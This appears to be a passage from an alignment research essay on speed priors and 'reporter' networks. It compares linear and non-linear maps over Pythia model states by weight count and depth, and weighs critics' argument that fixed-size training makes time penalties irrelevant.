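These experiments vary the power of a map, which isn't the same as its running time or even its size. For the largest Pythia model, whose state has 1,024 numbers, a linear map stores 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. If each layer of a non-linear map updates one half of the numbers from the other half and then does the reverse, each time through 64 hidden units, the layer has 131,072 weights. An eight-layer map then also has about a million.

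Both maps use each weight once per state, so they also need about the same number of multiplications. Neither a length penalty nor a time penalty would clearly separate them, although only the non-linear map can fit an untrained model. A depth penalty would separate them, because the non-linear map has many more sequential steps.

The experiments also don't include anything like trial division, which is very short but takes 2⁸⁰ steps. In these maps, more computation generally means more weights, because they have no loops that reuse weights. The maps are therefore more like circuits than programs, and the experiments can't show what happens when the choice is between a short, slow bridge and a long, fast one.

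Some critics go further and argue that speed priors have nothing to do with deep learning. Training adjusts the weights of one network whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different sizes. If every candidate takes the same number of steps, the time term in Levin complexity can't affect the choice. These critics would rather rely on measurements of how real networks generalise. Defenders of the theory reply that it can easily be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size. The critics asked for an example and didn't get one in that exchange.

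The critics are right that training a single reporter with a fixed structure doesn't reward speed unless designers add such a reward. But the fixed structure still limits computation. A network that performs 10⁹ operations per pass can't carry out 2⁸⁰ trial divisions, so training can never select that bridge, however short its description. This acts like a strict time limit, which designers set when they choose the size of the network.

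Designers can also train reporters of several sizes and compare them, as Sutter and colleagues did with their maps. A penalty on computation can then affect which reporter they keep. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers makes a separate pass for each piece of text it produces, so its running time can vary from question to question. Designers could penalise a reporter of this kind for every extra pass.
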